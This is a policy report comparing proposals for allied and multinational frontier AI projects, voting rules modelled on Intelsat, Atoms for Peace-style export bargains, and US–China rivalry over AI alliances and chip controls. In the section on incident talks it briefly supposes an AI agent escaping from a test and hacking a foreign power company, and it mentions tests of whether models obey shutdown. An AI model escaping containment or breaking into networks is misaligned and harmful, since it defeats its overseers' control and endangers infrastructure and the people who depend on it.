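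Belfield would keep a large role for companies because he thinks nationalisation is unrealistic. The government would have to buy the companies for trillions of dollars or fight them in court, and it has little recent experience of running such projects. A partnership would let the companies profit from the models and bring in private investors.

He claims that the United States would gain in three ways from including allies. The allies would share the cost, spreading the debt over several governments. They would also bring resources it lacks, such as ASML's machines and Canadian electricity. Finally, an American president could not easily use the project for a surprise attack, because allies and companies would have to know about the plan. A rival might therefore fear a joint project less than a purely American one.

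Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. It comes second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and the allied project's advantages matter little if governments cannot agree to start one.

Belfield's third advantage also depends on how much the allies can do once they learn of a plan they dislike. He expects the United States to make the decisions and merely consult them, though they could withdraw. That threat is weak once a government has paid for a cluster in Virginia. He models the project on the F-35 programme, in which Britain had to threaten to cancel a huge order to get the control it wanted. He also acknowledges that programme's notorious delays and overruns.

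### A partnership without the United States or China

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership in which "bridge powers" would build their own frontier models. Bridge powers are countries that have good researchers, data and some computing power but cannot sustain a frontier programme alone. They can lose access to American or Chinese models they rely on, but may fall behind economically and militarily if they avoid those models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative helped to develop the proposed partnership.

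The partnership would have a few core sites, since researchers work better in large groups and chips work better close together. Members could contribute money, computing power, data or staff. Appointed managers would run the project under the members' supervision, so that not every decision would need consensus. The plan leaves the founders to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. This question is the most likely to divide them, because a member that wants a commercial advantage will not want to publish.

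| | Belfield | Abecassis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Tens of millions of H100 equivalents for the largest run possible by 2030 | Existing public machines, plus five planned EU sites with at least 100,000 chips each |
| Cost of a leading training run in 2028 | $1–10 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Cost of a leading cluster in 2028 | $10–100 billion | $20.6 billion |
| Speed | A pilot first, then one chip generation at a time | A quick start, before entry becomes too expensive |
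| Final say | US government | Members, through appointed managers |

The cost estimates for 2028 are compatible, though Abecassis and colleagues warn that theirs rest on unreliable methods. Ten countries could split the cost of a $20.6 billion cluster for about $2 billion each. But they would have to keep paying, because a leading developer runs many experiments and replaces its clusters often.

The two proposals differ more on how much success depends on money and chips. Belfield assumes that larger training runs will keep producing better models, and says his case is much weaker if they do not. Abecassis and colleagues hope that better methods can make up for a smaller budget, and cite DeepSeek and Mistral as examples.

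They would need much better methods to make up for having less computing power. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 H100s, while the rest of the G7 had 79,000. If the five planned EU sites held 500,000 H100s between them, worked as one cluster and ran at 40 percent of peak speed for 100 days, they could perform about 1.7 × 10^27 operations. This is 17 times the old threshold for category 4E091, but only about a sixtieth of the 10^29 operations that Belfield thinks one training run could use by 2030. Newer chips would narrow the gap, though American companies would have them too.

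Most of the chips would also come from American companies, as Abecassis and colleagues concede. The United States could therefore stop the project from growing by changing its export rules. Members would still be safer than customers of an American model, because the chips they already own would keep working.

The proposal's optimism about staffing is based on a count in which 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The count includes people who moved to California years ago. The partnership would therefore have many researchers to invite, but the count gives little indication of how many would accept.

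### Votes by investment at Intelsat

Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites, is a closer precedent for a project with one dominant member. Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), the founders expected to spend $200 million, and each had votes equal to its percentage share of the cost. The United States had 61 percent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each.

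The United States could win an ordinary vote alone. On 14 listed matters, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, it also needed the support of other members holding at least 12.5 percent of the total vote. Britain and France together held 14.5 percent, which was enough. Canada, Australia and Japan together held only 8.5 percent, so the United States could not win these votes if every European member refused.

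For some decisions about the first satellites, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days. A united Europe could therefore delay those decisions but not block them. Britain had 8.4 points, so its support alone fell just short of what the Americans needed.

New members could take up to 17 percent of the votes in total, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore fall from 61 percent to no lower than about 50.6 percent (61 × 0.83).

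COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up, managed the network and hired contractors. Members could use inventions from this work without paying royalties, but only for the shared satellites. An AI project could copy that rule by letting partner laboratories use joint training methods only in the joint model. The rule would be hard to enforce, because an engineer who learns a better method will remember it at her next job.

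The allies accepted American control partly because they could not build a rival system, and partly because the agreement promised new terms later. Those terms took effect in 1973. The text in the United Nations Treaty Series capped any one governor's vote at 40 percent and divided the excess equally among the others. The board was to have about 20 governors, and they could pass an important decision in either of two ways:

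- At least four governors voted for it, with two-thirds of the votes between them.
- All but three governors voted for it, whatever their shares.

With 40 percent, the United States could block the first route on its own, but it needed at least three other governors to block the second. It had therefore lost its automatic veto nine years after Intelsat began.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, considers the bargain a success for both sides. Intelsat covered the whole world by 1969, when it helped broadcast the moon landing, and its Soviet rival stayed small. Competition from regional satellites and undersea cables later weakened Intelsat, and its members privatised it in 2001.

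Intelsat took only two years to set up, from the American law of August 1962 to the agreement of August 1964. The United States negotiated with a small group and postponed the hardest questions. An AI project might take longer, because the Netherlands and Taiwan control technology that the United States needs and can hold out for better terms. Delay would be expensive. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will multiply by 2.4 each year, so it would rise almost sixfold (2.4² ≈ 5.8) during two years of talks.

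### An example with five members

Suppose five states fund an AI project and vote in proportion to what they pay. A pays 55 percent, B pays 20, C and D pay 10 each, and E pays 5. The other four have 45 percent of the votes between them, so they cannot pass anything without A.

| Votes needed | Partners A needs to pass a decision | Who can block A |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 percent | None | Nobody |
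| At least 67 percent | B, or any two of C, D and E | B with any two of C, D and E |
| At least 80 percent | B with any one of C, D and E, or C, D and E together | B with any one of C, D and E, or C, D and E together |

If the threshold is 67 percent, A and B can make decisions without the other states because together they have 75 percent. Without B, A needs two of the smaller states, C, D and E, and any two bring the total to at least 70 percent. E therefore has as much influence as C or D in that case, although it pays half as much.

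With a threshold of 80 percent, B cannot block a decision alone because the other four hold exactly 80 percent, but it could if the treaty required "more than 80 percent". The founders should check the exact wording against their actual shares before they sign.

A rule that at least two states must agree changes only the 50 percent case, because A already needs a partner at the higher thresholds. At 50 percent, A would then need one partner, and the other four could block it by voting together. But A could choose whichever partner asked for the least. It might win E's vote with a contract for a local company, and B's larger payment would give B no advantage.

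Intelsat's later cap would change the votes much more. A would drop to 40 percent of the vote and the others would gain 3.75 points each, leaving B with 23.75 percent, C and D with 13.75 each, and E with 8.75. B, C and D could then outvote A on ordinary decisions with 51.25 percent. A government that pays 55 percent of the costs would probably refuse such a rule at the start, as the United States did in 1964.

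The project could use different voting thresholds for different decisions. A simple majority that includes at least two states would suit staffing and routine contracts. Releasing model weights should require 80 percent of the vote, because nobody can reverse a release. Stopping a training run on safety grounds should be easier, so perhaps any two members could pause one for 30 days. They could misuse this power to bargain over something else, but a limit of one pause per run would reduce the damage.

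### Intelsat rules for advanced AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the Intelsat model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founders would be the Five Eyes countries, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies to do the work.

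The United States would have 52 percent of the shares and the other founders 15 percent between them. Other countries and investors would get the rest, though companies could not vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or setting its goals, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

The United States could therefore run the project day to day, but any four of the nine founders could stop it from deploying a model. If every share carried a vote, the founders would together hold 67 percent of the votes, so they could reach two-thirds by themselves only if they were unanimous. If companies bought many of the shares, fewer shares would carry votes, and the founders could reach two-thirds more easily.

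Votes alone would not stop a host government from seizing the data centres. Forethought would put half of them outside the United States and give every founder's leaders access to switches that could shut them all down. The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could use them.

These are sensible aims, but the methods are unproven. The project has to decrypt a model in some form to run it, so a host that controls the building may find a way to copy the model while it is decrypted. The switches would also give each of nine governments, and anyone who hacked one of them, the power to halt everything. Forethought published the plan as unfinished work and expects many of the details to be wrong.

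### Concentrated power and a faster race

A single project would put enormous power in a few hands. Customers and governments can now choose between rival companies, and a project with a monopoly would end that choice. Forethought lists abuse of power and slower innovation among the drawbacks.

Supporters can answer that the likely alternative may be a project run by one government alone. Leaders who wanted to use a joint project against their own citizens would have to persuade or deceive several other democracies. This reply is good for a project in which allies can block deployment, but weaker for Belfield's, where allies might discover an abuse without having the votes to stop it.

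Rivals might also respond to a joint project by speeding up. Forethought proposes that the project pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, which would bring powerful AI sooner. The aim is to get far enough ahead to slow down later. A project with a long lead could spend months testing a dangerous model, while a company with close competitors might lose its customers if it did the same.

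Belfield adds that a joint project must already tell its members when a training run will start and how much computing power it will use. It could share some of this with China to reassure it, but Chinese officials might find ten countries working together more threatening than one. The plan also depends on the members keeping their lead. If China stole the weights or discovered better methods, the members would have sped up the race without gaining the time they sought.

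The Oxford partnership would add another competitor instead of merging existing ones, so it cannot guarantee the same pause. Its supporters hope that a responsible project would attract researchers and push companies to behave better, but companies under commercial pressure may not follow.

### More people and places to steal from

Each extra site that holds the model weights gives spies another chance to steal them. If each site had an independent 2 percent chance of theft per year, the chance of a theft from at least one of ten sites would be about 18 percent per year (1 − 0.98^10). Adding staff has a similar effect. Belfield cites the spy Klaus Fuchs, who reached Los Alamos through the British team, but points out that several Americans also spied on the project.

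The strongest reply is that several companies already keep frontier weights in their own data centres, so replacing their projects with one, at sites that meet RAND's highest security levels, could leave fewer places to attack. Belfield would keep the clusters in the United States and put its national security agencies in charge of protecting them. However, the private projects would close only late in his plan, so during the pilot the alliance would have one more target to defend.

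Protecting the weights from theft also conflicts with protecting the allies from the host country. Keeping everything in the United States makes the weights easier to guard but leaves the allies dependent on American goodwill. Forethought's scattered sites reduce that dependence but make the weights harder to guard. A compromise would be two or three sites in different countries, with staff from at least two members present whenever anyone handles the weights.

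### Companies that are already ahead

American companies have the chips, the staff and years of experience. Abecassis and colleagues report that these companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, against EU commitments of just over €20 billion. A new public project could take years to reach their current position.

A US-led project should hire the AI companies instead of competing with them. They might accept if governments offered bigger clusters, faster permits and a share of the profits. But they would give up a great deal, because Forethought's plan would make any developer without a contract stop frontier work. That developer's shareholders would surely fight the ban in court and in Congress.

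Bridge powers cannot hire the leaders as easily, and their cheapest alternative is to download an open-weight model. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that these models trail the best closed ones by about three months in some abilities and more than six months overall. They object to relying on them because licences can forbid military use and governments may stop developers from publishing more capable models. The second objection is stronger, because a country can keep using a model it has downloaded but cannot count on getting the next one.

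The partnership is therefore more convincing as insurance against that loss than as an attempt to overtake the American companies. Its members could start by building a model for a purpose they all share, such as defending government networks, and use that project to test their voting rules and security. If they never reached the frontier, they would still have working data centres, trained staff and shared data. They should commit to a frontier-sized cluster only after the first model works and they have agreed who may use it.

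## Dealing with states outside the alliance

Most countries will belong to neither the alliance nor a joint project. They will still buy AI, sell minerals and electricity to members, and suffer when a model causes harm. Members have four broad ways of dealing with them.

| Choice | What the outsider gets | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | No controlled technology | US refusal to sell China its best chips | The outsider finds or builds a substitute |
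| Sell under conditions | Technology it pays for | US chip licences for Malaysia | Suppliers struggle to check what happens after delivery |
| Reward restraint | Cheap or free technology | Atoms for Peace | The outsider may break its promise and keep the technology |
| Cooperate on narrow risks | Warnings and safety methods | US–China talks on AI incidents | Rivals may share little of value |

Governments can use several of these approaches at once. The United States bars most sales of advanced chips to China but has approved some. Jacob Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, defended those approvals as a way to stay ahead in innovation while spreading American technology, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*.

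### What Atoms for Peace offered

President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology in a speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. The Soviet Union and Britain had both tested atomic bombs by then, so the United States could no longer keep the technology to itself. Congress changed the law the next year to allow exports, and dozens of countries signed agreements.

A typical recipient got a small research reactor, with the United States paying up to half the cost. It also got enriched uranium for fuel, technical reports and training for its scientists. In return it promised to use all this only for peaceful purposes, not to pass it on without permission, and to allow inspections. Americans carried out the inspections at first, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, later took over much of the work.

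These promises covered only what the United States supplied. A recipient could still build a bomb with equipment it made itself or bought elsewhere. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, closed this gap for the countries that joined. Members without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire any and opened all their nuclear material to inspection.

Some recipients of civilian nuclear help went on to build bombs. India had promised to use its Canadian reactor peacefully, but Canada had no right to inspect it, and India called its 1974 test a peaceful explosion. Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, kept its American reactor under inspection and almost certainly made its weapons material in a French one that inspectors did not cover. Iran received an American research reactor in 1967. In 2010 it began enriching uranium to almost 20 percent, saying it needed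 the fuel for that reactor.

Nuclear exports also gave the United States influence. In 1976 South Korea dropped a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after American officials threatened to hold up financing for its power reactors. Political scientists disagree about the overall effect of civilian nuclear exports on the spread of weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries which received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes rarely went on to build bombs, partly because sanctions would hurt them more. Both may be right, since civilian help gives a country lasting expertise but also makes its power stations dependent on foreign fuel and parts for decades.

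### Copying the bargain for AI

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a similar bargain with three commitments. Members would regulate their own frontier developers to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of safe models, and stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. Membership would be open to most states that accept the terms. Each government would write common standards into its own law, and international experts and other members would check its enforcement. A member that failed to enforce the standards could lose access to advanced chips and models.

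The benefits might include subsidised use of models, help adapting them to local needs, cash or reserved computing power. O'Keefe wants poorer countries to help write this part of the agreement, because some of them think the nuclear version gave them less than it promised.

Belfield suggests a narrower Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. This would give a government one clear task and reward, but a country with no frontier developers would have to set up a regulator with almost nothing to regulate. Such a country could help more by stopping smugglers and keeping records of who rents its data centres.

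Power stations usually run on uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while bombs typically need about 90 percent, so a nuclear inspector can take a sample and measure it. AI inspectors would lack this advantage because the same chip can forecast harvests or search for software flaws. Proving that a chip is still in Nairobi would not show what its owner uses it for. O'Keefe admits that chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, and that nobody yet knows how well hardware could verify what a chip has been doing.

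O'Keefe also warns that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep the chips and weights it had received. Remote access avoids this because the supplier can end it. For the same reason, it is the least attractive benefit to recipients, who have had good reason to prefer their own chips since the United States cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026. Reserved computing power in a third country that both sides trust might be an acceptable compromise.

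The bargain also depends on the alliance having something to withhold. According to O'Keefe, the United States and its allies contributed more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain in 2024, so they can still bargain with chips. Ordinary models give them much less leverage, because any government can download a Chinese open-weight model without promising anything in return.

The United States would have to accept some restraint too. Under O'Keefe's plan, it would regulate its own developers, but its current federal testing framework is voluntary. If Washington urged another government to adopt binding rules, that government could fairly ask why American companies do not have to follow them.

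### The American AI Exports Program

On 21 October 2025, the US Commerce Department launched its own offer to outside states, the American AI Exports Program. Mintz's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations* describes the program as part of a wider plan to build an alliance, counter Chinese influence and coordinate export controls.

Under International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), groups of companies offer a complete package of hardware, data tools, models, security and applications. Buyers can choose only the parts they want. Most of the conditions apply to sellers:

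- At least 51 percent of the hardware's value should normally come from the United States.
- American owners should normally hold at least 51 percent of the company that owns the model, though an American firm may instead adapt and support a foreign open-weight model.
- Companies from "countries of concern", such as China, cannot join a group or act as its local partner, and the package cannot include their open-weight models.

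The programme sets very few conditions for buyers. A foreign government does not have to change its export laws, remove Chinese equipment or guard its data centres to a set standard. American officials still consider who will use the technology and for what, and the usual export licences are still required. Groups that the department selects get diplomatic help, priority in licence reviews and referrals for government finance, but no guarantee of a licence or a loan.

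In November 2026 the department chose 33 groups from 78 applications, The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports. The groups were led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM. A second route, for groups formed around a particular deal, was due to open on 30 November. The selection came within a day of the new chip rule, so officials were advertising American AI to Singaporean buyers just as they began to require licences for the chips.

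Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) argued before the selection that the programme might mostly be credited with sales that companies would have made anyway. The programme's call for proposals named no priority countries, and the first project marketed under it was a data centre in South Korea, a close ally that already buys American technology. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had advised concentrating on "swing markets" where private companies might invest too little.

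Some governments also fear becoming dependent on American suppliers. Just Security cites France, which put its national health data on Microsoft's cloud, then moved it to a domestic company after years of argument over possible American access. A package that American diplomats promote could make such fears worse. Just Security proposes letting the foreign buyer define its needs and choose among competing American bids. It also proposes making federal support depend on customer checks, cyber security and measures against smuggling.

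Those conditions should apply at least to buyers who receive subsidised loans, because the loans give them a reason to accept inspections. Buyers paying full price can more easily turn to a Chinese supplier. With conditions on its loans, the programme could do some of what Atoms for Peace did, instead of mainly helping American companies find customers.

### China's rival organisation

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 governments signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan becomes founding member of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan among the founders. WAICO is based in Shanghai, and its stated aims are international cooperation and AI governance under the principles of the UN Charter. The Standard (2026) reports that it has grown to 37 members, including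 Brazil, Malaysia and Vietnam.

Pax Silica mainly concerns supply chains and technology protection, while China presents WAICO as a way for developing countries to share in AI and help set its rules. A government could therefore want to join both.

Kazakhstan joined both the American AI initiative, Pax Silica, and the Chinese one, WAICO, within three weeks. Its AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June, and in July President Tokayev sat beside Xi Jinping at the AI conference in Shanghai. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* calls it the only country in both groups. Kemelova (2026), in *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions*, also lists Qatar as a WAICO signatory, which would put Qatar in both groups too, but other accounts do not support this.

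Kazakhstan depends on American hardware for its AI plans. Both its national supercomputers use Nvidia H200 chips, and the first started late because the government had to wait for an American export licence. RUSI reports that the country now plans a $10 billion data centre site with 100,000 processors, including Nvidia's newest. It also uses Chinese technology. It wants AI to become an export industry because oil makes up about half of its exports.

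### The letter telling states to choose

In August 2026 Reuters saw a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 countries that had signed its statement on AI opportunity in June (Jerusalem Post, 2026). Officials wrote that countries could not belong to both groups, and that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing." They described Pax Silica as a commitment that countries could not combine with conflicting initiatives, but did not name China.

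The draft was undated, and the department refused to comment on it. By early December there was no public report that the department had sent it. The Kazakh embassy in Washington did not answer Reuters' questions. In September, *Pax Silica или WAICO*, from Radio Free Europe's Russian-language service Азаттык Азия, described reports that Kazakhstan was under pressure to choose between the two groups. In late October, RUSI still counted Kazakhstan in both.

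China's embassy in Washington responded that it opposed politicising trade and technology issues. Croatia's digital ministry also answered questions about the draft. It told the business paper Lider that the Pax Silica declaration, which the European Commission had signed for the EU, was not binding and did not override EU law (*SAD traži od saveznika da odaberu stranu u AI utrci*). The ministry did not say what it would do if Washington demanded that it choose a side.

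An American official told Reuters that a country could hardly be a trusted partner while joining a project China had designed to promote a competing vision. The United States also argues that countries that depend on Chinese suppliers may come under pressure later, since China has used its control of critical minerals to retaliate in trade disputes. The San Francisco Declaration, reprinted by Tulsa Today, calls for diversified and trusted suppliers to reduce this dependence.

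Chinese officials object to this approach. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said in November that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed groups and ideological divisions, according to VOA (2026). Her government has not always followed that principle. Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some leading Chinese models. The American position has also shifted, since the State Department said when it launched Pax Silica that it did not mean to isolate any country.

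Singapore wants its systems to work with both American and Chinese AI. This is sensible for a small trading country and mostly poses little danger to the United States. A hospital in Singapore, for example, can use a Chinese model to sort X-rays without giving China any American technology. The risk is much greater if a data centre there rents restricted chips to a Chinese company.

An alliance should therefore restrict particular acts instead of membership in other groups. It could require Kazakhstan to stop Chinese companies from using its American chips and to let inspectors verify this, without asking it to leave WAICO. The United States can enforce this because it licenses the chips. Expulsion from Pax Silica would be a weaker threat, since membership has never guaranteed a licence, and the United States might lose access to Kazakh minerals if it expelled Kazakhstan.

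The new chip licence requirements do not match WAICO membership. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are members and are among the five countries affected, but Vietnam, also a member, is not affected.

### Talks with China about accidents

The United States kept talking to China while tightening its controls. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The system was not yet working in mid-November, and VOA reports that the two governments still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said they would use that month's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work on warnings and on sharing ways to test advanced models. Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet there on 19 November, the day the new chip licence requirements took effect.

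The Cold War offers a precedent for doing both. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* points out that American and Soviet companies and agencies competed to sell reactors to developing countries while their governments negotiated arms control. In 1971 the two governments agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might cause a nuclear explosion. CoCom, the allied committee on exports to communist states, kept its embargo throughout.

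A warning can be useful without giving away much technology. Suppose an American AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. American officials could report when it happened, which network addresses the agent used and how to block it, without describing how it was trained. Chinese officials would then be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. They might still suspect a lie, so the two sides should agree in advance on what a warning will contain.

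Sharing test methods with states outside the alliance carries a risk, because a good test for dangerous abilities can also help a developer improve those abilities. The allied governments could start by sharing ways to check whether a model obeys a shutdown command, and keep tests of weapons knowledge to themselves.

### Whether exclusion slows a rival

Export controls can keep a rival behind, as their supporters intend, while also giving it a reason to build its own technology, as critics warn. Suppose China would take ten years to match American chips if it could buy them freely, but only seven if it could not. The controls would leave it with worse chips for seven years, but American companies would lose their advantage three years earlier. A government might accept that trade-off if it expects the next five years to be decisive, but refuse it if it is planning for a longer competition.

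RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025) argues that the controls slowed China's access to advanced chips without stopping its progress, and cites estimates that the chip industry lost tens of billions of dollars in revenue. Nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls, but it was already spending heavily on its own chip industry before the American rules of October 2022, so those rules cannot explain all of its progress.

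The evidence from models seems at first to favour the critics. A commentary in Lawfare (2026), an American national security publication, argues that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening controls. It also reports that on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026.

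Those figures measure popularity among developers who can easily switch to a cheaper model. They leave out most ChatGPT users and companies that buy directly from American developers. Many Chinese open-weight models also run on American chips in American data centres, so their success does not mean that Chinese chips have replaced American ones.

Another Lawfare article instead attributes the narrowing gap to American policy, which it says swung between strict and lax because strict controls hurt American companies. It argues that these swings let China stockpile equipment legally. Chinese developers then used American chips to get within a few months of the leading American models. If this is right, their progress is weak evidence of what consistent controls would have achieved. This account also suggests that an alliance whose members cannot bear the lost sales should choose a shorter control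 list and enforce it steadily.

Chips have been much harder to replace than models. In June 2026 Just Security judged that chip shortages still prevented China from exporting complete AI systems as advanced as American ones, although China could combine the chips it had with other infrastructure and state support. Kazakhstan's experience supports this, since it waited for an American licence for its first supercomputer even though it borders China. But Kazakhstan is only one buyer, and it made that choice before China had increased its chip production.

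Exclusion can also provoke retaliation. The Washington Examiner's *The missing half of Trump's AI strategy* (2026) reports that in June 2026 China put 10 American companies on its export control list and barred nearly 50 from government contracts, after the Pentagon blacklisted dozens of Chinese firms. Allies are vulnerable to similar pressure. The Standard cites International Energy Agency data showing that China is the largest refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 percent. Members should stockpile these minerals and find other refiners before they announce restrictions that China is likely to retaliate against.

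Refusing to sell chips to countries other than China still delays them, but customers refused an ordinary model mostly turn to a Chinese one. An alliance should therefore sell most models without conditions and impose conditions only on chips and the few models with dangerous abilities that no open-weight model can match. It would have to review the restricted models every few months, because a restriction does little good once anyone can download an equivalent.
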